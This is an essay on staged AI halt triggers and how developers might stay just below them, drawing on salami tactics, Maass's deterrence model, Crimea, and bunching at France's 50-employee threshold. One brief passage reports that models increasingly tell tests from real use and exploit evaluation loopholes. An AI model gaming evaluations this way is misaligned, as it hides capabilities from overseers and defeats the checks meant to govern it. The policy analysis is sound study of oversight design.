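# Staying just below the trigger: small capability steps and graduated AI halt conditions

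## How a ladder of halt triggers works, and three ways to stay below a rung

A trigger ladder is a plan for restraining AI development in stages as systems become more capable. Each rung is a trigger, a condition that the parties to a rule fix in advance. Once an AI system meets that condition, the parties must respond in a stated way, for instance by reporting a test result or admitting outside testers. Higher rungs are set at greater levels of capability and require stronger responses. The top rung requires a halt, meaning the parties must stop training or developing more capable AI systems. Other writers call a trigger a threshold, a tripwire or a red line.

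Such a rule imposes little burden until the danger is close, so people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same text. But nothing happens until a result reaches a rung, and AI developers have a good deal of control over how high their results are. A developer can gain a lot of capability in small steps without ever triggering the response, much as states gain territory through what Thomas Schelling and other deterrence theorists call salami tactics.

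### What a trigger can rest on

The idea took its present form in 2023, when the first AI companies published policies of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, explained it in a 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are.

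Karnofsky's example is a model that can coach a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend on the attempt. Karnofsky counts the model as having the capability if the attempt would have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. A developer with such a model could release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and would have to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could do neither should not even store the model. In practice, Karnofsky adds, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model has the capability. The developer halts only if it lacks the safeguards, and can resume once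 they are in place.

Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) listed six capabilities that might deserve a trigger. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and one concerns automating AI research. A capability qualified only if, without strong safeguards, it would carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

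Several of the six depend on the word "dramatically", as in dramatically speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and give illustrative figures only in footnotes. Karnofsky saw the problem with loose wording in the company policies of the time, which combined vague triggers with easy tests, such as whether a model could answer questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is far from the dangerous capability on almost any reading of the trigger, but once models pass, the result settles very little and everyone can read the trigger as they like. He therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could then show that, so he argued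 that developers should act as if the capability might well be there.

A trigger can also be based on training compute, which is easier to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It tends to rise with capability, and it can be monitored because it depends on specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that uses a compute threshold. Above the threshold, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) would audit a model at intervals during its development. Crossing the threshold would not itself halt development, but if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused. The paper gives no figure for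 the threshold and leaves the institutes to set and revise it.

Some of the earlier proposals they review look more like a full ladder. Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 250 times as high. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues instead draw their lines at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, with a prohibition above the second line until adequate means of safety and control exist. An inspector can check a FLOP count, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A limit based on "unacceptable risk" addresses the danger directly, but two experts with the same test results can disagree in good faith about whether a model exceeds it.

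None of these ladders is in force. As of early December 2026, no known international agreement obliges anyone to halt AI development at a set level of capability, and the most recent initiatives are still requests. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that would, among other tasks, bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

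Two months later Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, turned to domestic law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let US regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values. He rejects a general pause. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He called for a pause and an international slowdown deal, which he treated as something governments have yet to negotiate.

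Safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which AI capability levels call for which safeguards or limits, are mostly voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of these policies into law. Evidence on how people behave just below a halt trigger therefore has to come from these frameworks and from similar, older thresholds in territorial disputes, ordinary regulation, arms control and export law.

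### A ladder with rungs at 50, 70 and 85

Suppose a ladder of triggers is based on a set of tests that gives every new model a capability score from 0 to 100. At 50, the developer must report the score to a regulator. At 70, it must let outsiders test the model. At 85, it must halt.

A developer can avoid the halt by stopping short, which means choosing a design or a level of effort that keeps the measured value just under a rung. It can tune its model to finish at 84 by testing during training and ending the run when the score gets close, or by leaving out training data that would have raised the score further. In both cases the model really is an 84. The developer can also put less effort into testing. As the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, a model that seems to lack a capability can turn out to have it when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it more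 tools. A developer that tests half-heartedly can therefore get an 84 from a model that a skilled and patient team would have scored at 90.

Even an accurate score of 84 may become outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power as it works out an answer. A model can thus pass its test at 84 and reach 88 some months later without another large training run. The increase may go unnoticed unless the rule requires a new test.

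The second tactic, splitting, divides one large gain into parts that are each too small to meet a trigger alone. A developer with a model at 60 and the means to build one at 84 could get there in six releases of four points each: 64, 68, 72, 76, 80 and 84. This doesn't avoid the rungs described here, because they measure the level a model has reached, and the third release still crosses 70. Splitting works when part of the rule depends on the size of the step. For example, because full testing is expensive, a regulator might reasonably require it only for a release that improves on its predecessor by five points or more. None of the six releases would then qualify, so nobody would take an official reading at 72 or bring in the outside testers. A trigger based on the total change since the last full test would catch this.

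Splitting a large capability gain into small releases also affects how much attention it gets. A jump from 60 to 84 would probably start a public argument about whether the halt should be set at 85. Six modest releases may not, and by the last one the regulator and the public will have grown used to models scoring in the low eighties.

The third tactic is a measurement dispute, a disagreement over whether a result close to a rung lies above or below it. The model reads 86, above the rung at 85, and the developer says that the test is wrong. The developer will often have a respectable case, because all tests have error. Suppose that repeated readings follow a bell curve around the model's true score, with a standard deviation of two points. A model whose true score is 84 will then read 86 or higher about one time in six. But a model whose true score is 86 will read below 85 about 31 percent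 of the time, and a developer is unlikely to contest that result. If the developer may test that second model three times and submit whichever reading it prefers, the chance of at least one reading below 85 rises to about two in three.

The 86 may also be misleading for reasons that are harder to deal with than random scatter. It may be too high because the training data included similar questions and the model memorised the answers. Small changes in a test's wording can move a score considerably. The test may also measure the wrong thing. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti argues that a model that fails, however, is probably safe in that respect. A developer with an 86 can argue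 that passing doesn't prove danger, and may be right.

The outcome then depends on who carries the burden of proof. Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show a model is dangerous, and so wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals the same review covers, would make developers show a model is safe, as other high-risk industries must, though they concede nobody can yet do this fully for AI. A doubtful 86 would let development continue under Righetti's assumption but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's rule, which might also stop it at a doubtful 84.

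A developer can also combine these tactics by splitting its capability gains into small steps until it reaches 84, stopping there while it prepares the next model, and contesting the first reading above 85.

### The same scores from caution, chance and avoidance

Someone outside the company sees only the scores 64, 68, 72, 76, 80 and 84. A developer that planned every step to stay under the halt would produce this series, but so would one that improved its models at a steady pace, released each when it was ready and has not reached 85 yet. Another developer might have stopped at 84 because its safety staff asked for time, or because it ran out of money. An outsider cannot tell from the scores which of these happened, and one company releases too few leading models for a statistical pattern to settle it.

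Low scores can arise without any decision by the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Training plans, interim scores and the reasons staff gave for ending a run would settle the question, but they are held inside the company. Anthropic's recent delay of a model shows how little of this the public sees. In November 2026 the company said it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside had seen the original date or will see the new one, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. Its author still believes that something changed, because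 the delay also appears in Anthropic's stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That seems fair, since a statement made under legal liability is better evidence of a company's reasons than a blog post, though weaker than an inspection would be.

Mandatory risk reports might help, but the commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a report that is hard for developers to game. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would do better, since they could read the plans as well as the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but according to thezvi, neither has fully given it yet, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

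A regulator needs to know more than a developer's motive. If 85 marks the point where the danger begins, a developer that keeps its models at an accurately measured 84 has complied, whatever its reasons, and the ladder has worked. The rule has failed if the 84 comes from a weak test, or if the developer has moved its gains into abilities that the tests do not cover. It may also have failed if harm can occur below 85. Karnofsky himself thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, and a dozen widely used models at 84 could add up to such a risk even if every developer complied. Each case of people stopping just below a threshold therefore raises the question of whether stopping there is compliance or a sign that the rule has failed.

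## Territory taken slice by slice: salami tactics in deterrence theory

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian party politics. In the late 1940s the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by inciting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear strategy, applied the idea to the Cold War in *Arms and Influence* (1966). When a state has promised to fight if its rival crosses a certain line, a rival that wants to avoid a fight can begin crossing it "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction", Schelling wrote, and then enlarge the intrusion so gradually that no single moment calls for the promised response.

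Thomas Schelling thought a child must have invented salami tactics. A boy whose parents have told him to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which hardly counts as going in. Then he stands up, no wetter than before. He starts walking about and goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are shouting at him to come back. They don't object sooner because each step differs so little from the one they have just allowed.

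For decades people used the term without defining it. In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass (2021) gave it a four-part definition. First, the two sides are long-standing rivals, and each counts the other's gain as its own loss. Second, one of them carries out a fait accompli, meaning it changes the situation without the other's consent and leaves the other to accept the change or bear the burden of reversing it. Third, the change is small enough that major retaliation looks unlikely. Fourth, more such changes may follow. Maass doesn't require a master plan, so a state that takes one slice and only then sees the chance of another is also using salami tactics. So is a state whose first attempt fails, because he defines salami tactics as a policy, whatever its outcome.

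In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), Dan Altman, who has collected much of the data on land grabs, uses a robbery to explain the fait accompli. An armed criminal who wants a wealthy man's wallet can shoot him and take it, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can snatch the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. The snatcher doesn't need a believable threat to take the wallet, though one helps him keep it. The victim, instead of the criminal, must now choose between starting a fight and losing the wallet.

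A fait accompli can also happen all at once. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) contrasts Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, a single decisive act, with North Korea's long series of limited attacks, each small enough to make a response from South Korea and the United States unlikely. Only the gradual kind is salami tactics. A developer that secretly trained a model far beyond a halt trigger would be acting in a single step, as Egypt did, and a rule against small steps would not help.

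### How Russia took Crimea

Maass argues that salami tactics appeal most to a state under five conditions: its rival would suffer greatly by retaliating, the rival probably could not undo the gain, the state gives up little to make the gain, the rival does not expect to lose much more, and the state expects further gains. Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 met all five conditions.

In February 2014, after mass protests had brought down Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, soldiers in unmarked uniforms set up checkpoints between Crimea and the mainland. They quickly took the parliament, the airports and the military bases. By the time Ukraine's leaders understood the extent of the takeover, they could have reversed it only by fighting from a hopeless position, and the interim government told its personnel not to resist. Russia suffered few losses, because its forces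 were far stronger locally and met almost no opposition. The United States had the strength to retaliate, but President Obama said, "We don't need a war." Russia had nuclear weapons, and Crimea was peripheral to American interests.

Russia also gave its critics reasons to hope that it would stop there. President Putin described the soldiers as local self-defence groups who might have bought their Russian-looking uniforms in shops, and admitted only later that Russian servicemen had been involved. He cited the safety of ethnic Russians and a referendum whose official result was 97 percent in favour on a turnout of 83 percent. His own Human Rights Council let slip figures of 50 to 60 percent in favour on a turnout of 30 percent. Half a century earlier, Schelling had described this manoeuvre, in which a state probes a commitment while "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized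 if one meets resistance". Most observers did not believe Putin. The same year, Russia incited a separatist war in Donetsk and Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine.

Maass's other historical case shows that salami tactics do not depend on nuclear weapons. Between 1810 and 1819 the United States took Florida from Spain in pieces. President Madison sent agents to encourage local revolts, then annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810 and the one around Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized all but one of Spain's remaining forts in Florida, and President Monroe rebuked him firmly enough to persuade the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had acted without orders. Spain was losing its empire elsewhere and could not also fight a war over Florida. It most wanted a firm border with Spanish Mexico in return for ceding the territory. The treaty of 1819 gave it that border, but six years later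 the United States was asking newly independent Mexico to move it.

Maass chose both cases because they fit his model closely, so they illustrate how salami tactics work but don't show how often states in the same position hold back. His article came too early to include Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which proved right those who had feared in 2014 that Russia would want more than Crimea.

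### The defender's arithmetic

Maass sets out his reasoning in a two-move model. A state decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, and its rival then decides whether to accept the result or retaliate. A rival that accepts loses the influence the state has just gained, *i*, and expects to lose a further amount, *x*, to later moves. A rival that retaliates loses *r* from the retaliation itself. The retaliation works with probability *v*, in which case the rival loses nothing more. Otherwise, the rival loses *i* and *x* as well.

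Accepting therefore costs *i* + *x*, while retaliating costs *r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*) on average. Accepting is cheaper when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

The right-hand side is the loss the defender can expect to prevent by retaliating. If retaliating would cause the defender a greater loss than that, a rational defender does not retaliate.

Suppose a disputed territory is worth 24 to the defender, who loses 11 by retaliating, whether or not it works, and retaliation works half the time. If the aggressor takes everything at once, retaliation saves 12 on average. That is more than 11, so the defender fights. Now suppose the aggressor takes a slice worth 4, and the defender regards it as an isolated incident. Retaliation would save only 2 on average, so the defender lets the slice go.

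A defender with more foresight does better, but only briefly. Suppose it knows from the start that the aggressor plans to take the territory in six slices of 4 each.

| Slice | Loss now (*i*) | Later loss (*x*) | Retaliation can expect to save | Defender's best response at a cost of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 12 | Retaliate |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 | Accept |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 | Accept |
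| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | Accept |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Accept |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Accept |

The defender has a good enough reason to fight only at the first slice, because less remains to save after each one. But that is also when it has the least evidence of what the aggressor intends. Suppose it assigns probability *q* to all five later slices following, and assumes that otherwise none will. Its expected later loss is then 20*q*, and retaliation is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.9. So the aggressor only has to leave a 10 percent doubt that it will continue, and even a poor excuse may do that.

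These results depend on several assumptions, some of them easy to doubt. One is that retaliation does the defender the same harm whether it answers a slice or the loss of the whole territory. That is roughly true if the only available response is war. If the harm shrank in proportion to the slice, retaliating against a slice of 4 would do the defender about 1.8 of harm, and it would accept that to save an expected 2 even if it foresaw no further slices. Salami tactics work best against a defender whose only response is drastic. Maass therefore advises governments to prepare less drastic ones, such as sanctions, cyber operations or a fait accompli of their own elsewhere. If a response did the defender 5 of harm in the example above, a foresighted defender would have reason to use it at each of the first four slices.

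The example also treats past losses as permanent. At the second slice, the defender can save that slice and the later ones but cannot recover the first. If successful retaliation restored the original border, the defender could expect to save 12 at every slice and would have as much reason to fight over the sixth as over the first. An AI trigger that counts all change since the last full test relies on the same logic. The calculation also assumes that stopping one slice stops all the later ones, that the chance of success never changes, and that the defender cares about future losses as much as present ones. It gives no separate weight to reputation, although a state might fight for a worthless island to show other rivals that it keeps its word.

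An aggressor that expects its rival to accept needs only to gain more than the operation costs. If it expects retaliation, it must also allow for punishment and the chance of losing what it took. It then goes ahead if (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*) > *c* + *u*, where *c* is the cost of the operation, *u* is the punishment, and *x* is now the further gain the aggressor expects for itself. Maass thinks this describes Putin's position over Crimea. Putin probably expected sanctions, and by the end of 2015 his prime minister put their cost to Russia at more than $100 billion. But the chance that anyone would reverse the annexation was very small, and in Putin's eyes the gains, which included a secure naval base and a rise of about 20 points in his approval rating, still outweighed the sanctions.

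### How often states gain land this way

Altman's figures suggest that states usually gain territory by seizing it rather than by threatening for it. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) quotes a journal article that counts 112 land grabs by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to cede territory. These are counts of gains, not rates of success, so they do not show that a state does better by grabbing land than by threatening for it. They also leave out private threats, some of which may have worked. Even if the true number of coerced cessions were three times as high, land grabs would still outnumber them by almost three to one.

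In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 were aimed at a geographical gray area, meaning an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of border whose position is unclear. Disputes arise in gray areas anyway, so some of this pattern would appear even if nobody were looking for weak spots. But Altman argues that a red line is especially vulnerable if it leaves any gray area, geographical or otherwise, because a rival can take what the line fails to cover without openly attacking. He traces this behaviour through the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, where he says each side competed to find ways to advance without firing on the other.

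This tactic has worked well on islands. Altman's 2018 slides count 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that after 1945 states came to favour places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Attempts to conquer whole countries became rarer, but attempts to take small pieces of them did not. He concludes that states have mainly learned to avoid provoking war, and that respect for borders explains much less of the change than earlier scholars believed.

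Even a small seizure of territory can start a war. According to the Dickey Center's notice *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. Altman traces many of the seizures to national image, domestic politics or the ambitions of army officers. An aggressor with such motives may not weigh costs and gains as Maass's model assumes, and may therefore misjudge how much the other side will tolerate.

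Some analysts think the danger to the United States is smaller than this literature implies. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues there is little evidence that rivals are planning faits accomplis against the country. It accepts that a large conquest by this method would be easier and cheaper to deter than the limited ones that occur, so the disagreement is mostly about scale.

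Altman calls clearer public red lines "no panacea" for small seizures, and Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary can ignore a public red line altogether. Altman prefers tripwires, which in deterrence theory are small bodies of troops in the path of an attack, like the Western garrisons in Cold War Berlin. Such troops could not win, but an aggressor would have to kill them to advance, and no government could dismiss their deaths as minor. Maass is less enthusiastic about tripwires. He thinks forces should be strong enough to slow the attacker down, because a tripwire still leaves the defender to decide afterwards whether to go to war. This objection is strong in his own model, where the defender's incentive to give way comes entirely from having to choose second. But troops who can defend a place are expensive, and the places most exposed to salami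 tactics tend to be the ones a defender values least.

Altman has also applied his theory to capabilities. In *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (2017), he and Nicholas Miller ask where a government should draw a line against a country that may be seeking nuclear weapons: at enriching uranium, building a weapon, or testing one. The country can exploit any of these choices. Other governments can detect a nuclear test fairly easily, but a country can stop just short of a test and be very close to having a reliable weapon. A ban on enrichment applies much earlier, but enrichment also produces fuel for power stations, so a government that objects to it must either oppose a civilian industry or argue about how much enrichment is too much. Designers of a halt ladder face a similar choice between an early line that catches a lot of harmless work and a late one that leaves little time to act.

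### Which lines hold

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, devised the best-known escalation ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965) he arranged the possible stages of a conflict between nuclear powers on 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Neighbouring rungs often differ only in degree, but Kahn marked six thresholds where the conflict changes in kind. One of these, between rungs 20 and 21, separates non-nuclear conflict from the deliberate use of nuclear weapons.

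A halt ladder resembles Kahn's escalation ladder, but it tracks one party's progress and fixes the responses in advance. Kahn was describing moves open to both sides, which could skip rungs or climb back down, and neither had promised a particular response when the other reached a given rung. His distinction between ordinary rungs and six thresholds still applies to halt ladders. A rival might not be sure that a government had moved up an ordinary rung, but everyone would notice if it crossed a threshold by using a nuclear weapon.

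Schelling explained why such thresholds matter. Two enemies who cannot negotiate may still want to limit a war, and each has to guess which limit the other will respect. They are most likely to settle on one that stands out. His best example is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe left unused throughout the Second World War. "No gas" is a rule both sides can understand without discussing it. A rule allowing some gas would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom, which enemies at war had no means of doing. Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons. The smallest might do no more damage than a large conventional bombardment, but everyone can see the difference between using one and using none, while no particular yield stands out as a limit.

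By this standard, a halt at 85 on a scale of 100 is a weak limit. Models at 84 and 86 aren't noticeably different, so anyone who has lived with a model at 84 will find it hard to see why one at 86 should stop an industry. A written agreement helps, because the parties can point to the number they all signed. But the difficulty Schelling identified returns as soon as someone proposes moving the number to 88.

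The most conspicuous place for a limit may not be where the danger begins. A ban on nuclear weapons, for example, still allows armies to destroy a city with conventional bombs. An AI rule could likewise be based on something that everyone can recognise and miss the capability that matters. To put the limit in the right place, a designer may have to accept a somewhat arbitrary number and find other ways to defend it.

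Some slices also make the next one easier to take, because the defender loses some of its means of resistance along with the land. The political scientist James Fearon examined this problem in a 1997 conference paper on bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategically placed land. In the worked example above, the defender's chance of reversing a seizure stayed at 0.5. If the first slice contained the hills overlooking the rest, that chance might fall to 0.4, and the defender could expect to save 8 instead of 10 by retaliating at the second slice.

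Fearon found that bargaining over the sources of power need never lead to war, even though a state losing power this way might be expected to fight early, before it grows too weak. At each step the stronger side can ask for slightly less than the other would fight over, so the other side is better off conceding. This keeps the peace, but the weaker state may eventually concede nearly everything. Maass adds in a note that Thomas Chadefaux has shown the result fails if the two sides value the future differently.

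AI developers can gain bargaining power in a similar way. A company that sells a model scoring 76 earns money to train the next one and wins customers who would object to a halt, so it may be better able to resist the rule by the time its models approach 85.

### How a regulator's position differs

Much of this theory assumes rivalry. Maass says a key assumption of his model is that each side sees the other's gain as its own loss, but a regulator does not have that relationship with the companies it oversees. When a developer's model improves from 64 to 68, the regulator loses nothing, and other people may benefit from better medical advice or cheaper software. In Maass's notation, *i* may be zero or even negative for such a release. The rule permits the release and blocking it could do more harm than good, so a regulator that allows it is not showing a lack of resolve.

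Harm from AI may also follow a different pattern from the loss of territory. The defender in the table has less to save at every step because territory is lost piece by piece. Suppose instead that nearly all the harm from AI comes from models above 85. All of that harm is then still ahead after each release below that level. If we again value what is at stake at 24 and give intervention an even chance of working, the regulator can expect to save 12 by acting at the sixth release, just as it could at the first, so delay does not by itself weaken the case for acting.

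Small capability steps may weaken the regulator's ability to act. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so intervention may become less likely to work. The cost of intervening can also rise as hospitals and businesses come to depend on the models and on steady improvements to them. If that cost rose from 11 to 13, the regulator in this example would give way, although it had as much to save as before. The result would look like salami tactics, but it could happen without any developer intending it.

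Regulators also have powers that a defender of territory lacks. They can demand records, order a new test, impose a fine or rewrite the rule, and none of these is nearly as destructive as a war. A regulator can therefore reasonably respond to small breaches on the lower rungs of a halt ladder, where Maass's arithmetic favours it. At the top rung, however, a halt is about as disruptive whether a model has exceeded the limit by one point or by ten. An official who must stop a large industry over a single point is in nearly the same position as a government that can answer the loss of an island only by going to war.

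If the parties to a ladder are states, they are again rivals. The United States and China may each regard the other's progress in AI as a loss to itself, and no authority above them can order tests or impose fines. This is why salami slicing is also raised as an objection to schemes for AI deterrence between states. The history of territorial disputes is a better guide to an international ladder than to a domestic one.

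The territorial analogy is a less reliable guide to intentions. Altman's data cover acts that were necessarily deliberate, since someone has to send soldiers across a border even when a government denies giving the order. A run of AI releases just below a threshold does not prove intent in the same way.

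## Firms of 49 employees, deposits under $10,000 and projects cut into parts

Given enough cases, economists can often detect avoidance of a threshold without knowing anyone's motives. If a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees, for example, they count the firms of each size and look for an unusual cluster just below 50 and a gap just above it. They call this pattern bunching.

The hard part of measuring bunching is estimating how many cases would fall just below the threshold without the rule. Small firms outnumber large ones, so a country would have more firms with 49 employees than with 50 even if no rule distinguished between them. Method Atlas' *Bunching Estimation*, a teaching guide, describes the standard solution. The researcher plots the number of cases at each value, fits a smooth curve to the values away from the threshold, and extends the curve across the gap. The curve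 estimates how many cases would fall there if nobody reacted to the rule. The bunching is the excess over that estimate just below the threshold.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms at each size from 46 to 49 and 95 at each size from 50 to 53, but the researcher finds 130 at each of the lower sizes and 60 at each of the higher ones. There are then 120 more firms than predicted below the threshold and 140 fewer above it. These figures are close, which suggests that most of the missing firms moved below the threshold. An excess with no matching shortage would need another explanation.

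The size of the cluster depends on whether the burden grows gradually past the threshold or arrives all at once. When an income tax rate goes up at a threshold, the higher rate usually applies only to income above it, so earning one more dollar costs a few extra cents. Economists call this a kink. At a notch, the whole burden arrives at once, so people have a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, and a halt to AI development would be a very large notch.

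### The French threshold of 50 employees

Under French labour law, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on new duties. It must set up a works council, through which it consults staff, with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. Among other duties, it must also form a health and safety committee, introduce a profit-sharing plan and send the authorities monthly details of its labour contracts.

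The best-known estimate of what these rules cost comes from Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. They used the tax returns of 41,067 French manufacturing firms that had between 10 and 1,000 employees in 2000. They expected firm sizes to follow a power law, under which every doubling of size reduces the number of firms by the same proportion. This is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a break in it is easy to see. In the French data, the number of firms with *n* employees is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−1.8</sup>, so there should be only about 4 percent fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

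The real drop is far sharper. The number of firms rises above the line from about 46 employees, falls steeply at 50, and from about 59 follows a second line, parallel to the first but lower. Firms with 49 employees are also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 percent of them had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52.

Garicano and colleagues turned this pattern into a cost by asking what burden would make profit-seeking firms behave this way. In their model, a firm whose manager has ability *a* produces *a f*(*n*) with *n* workers, and each extra worker adds less than the one before. If the wage is *w*, its profit is

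*a f*(*n*) − *wn* with 49 workers or fewer

*a f*(*n*) − (1 + *t*)*wn* − *F* with 50 or more

Here *t* is the extra cost the rules add for each worker, as a share of the wage, and *F* is a fixed cost. A firm that would ideally have 52 workers makes more profit by stopping at 49. A more able manager gains enough from growth to accept the rules, and then has no reason to stop at 50. A firm that would profit equally from staying at 49 or accepting the rules would have 59 workers if it accepted them, so the model predicts no firms with 50 to 58. Garicano and colleagues attribute the firms that do appear in that range to errors in counting staff and to the expense of hiring many people at once.

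They estimate the cost per worker, *t*, at 2.3 percent of the wage. To their surprise, the fixed cost, *F*, is negative, at −0.94 of a worker's annual wage, perhaps because the required records also help firms run their business. A firm with 50 employees bears an extra cost of 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about 0.21 of a worker's annual wage. At 100 employees, the cost is about 1.4 annual wages. In the model, about 2.9 percent of firms stay at 49 employees to avoid the extra cost.

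The rules cost the whole economy an estimated 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Little of this comes from firms that stop at 49 employees. With flexible wages, output falls by only 0.02 percent, and nearly all the rest of the 1.3 percent is what firms above the threshold spend on complying. The larger figure comes mainly from unemployment, because French wages cannot fall far enough to offset the extra cost of labour. Neither figure includes wider benefits such as fewer workplace accidents. A visible cluster of firms below a threshold can therefore account for only a small part of a large total cost.

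### Did the firms stay small, or only declare fewer staff?

This assumes that firms declaring 49 employees really had 49. Garicano and colleagues doubted that false reports mattered much. Employers who lied to the tax or social security authorities risked heavy fines and prison, and in 2009 France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, came to a different conclusion by checking the tax returns against payroll records. These records are hard to manipulate because an employer must file an entry for each worker and can be fined for each one that is wrong or missing. When the researchers used them to recalculate every firm's headcount by the tax form's definition, the average number of staff at the end of each quarter, the cluster at 49 disappeared.

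They then compared the two figures for each firm. Only 10 to 20 percent of firms had declared the correct number, so much of the error was probably innocent. But the share that declared too few jumped from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms became more likely to leave out exactly enough employees to report 49 (one if they really had 50, two if they had 51, and so on), a pattern that careless counting would not produce.

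Askenazy and colleagues also explain why the inspectors did not prevent this. The headcount on the tax form does not affect a firm's tax bill, a false one carries no tax penalty, and labour inspectors use other definitions of firm size. But the declared figure usually becomes public with the firm's accounts, and a trade union looking for firms without a works council has little other information. The legal threshold is based on full-time equivalents measured over many months, which employees would struggle to calculate, so in practice the declared headcount had become the trigger.

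Data on works councils support this account. The share of firms with a council the following year rises from about 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared headcount passes 49, but shows practically no jump when the real full-time equivalent passes 50. Profit-sharing payments follow the same pattern. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as similar firms that didn't, so the rule does not seem to have held them back.

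Garicano and colleagues also found a jump at 50 in payroll data, in the headcount for 31 December, though it was fainter than in the tax returns. Askenazy and colleagues see none in the equivalent figures, but their data cover a different year and are not limited to manufacturing. Garicano and colleagues also found unusually high productivity and investment per worker just below 50, and took this as a sign that firms really were restricting their size. False reports could produce the same result, because a firm that has 52 workers and declares 49 will appear to invest 6 percent more per worker than it does.

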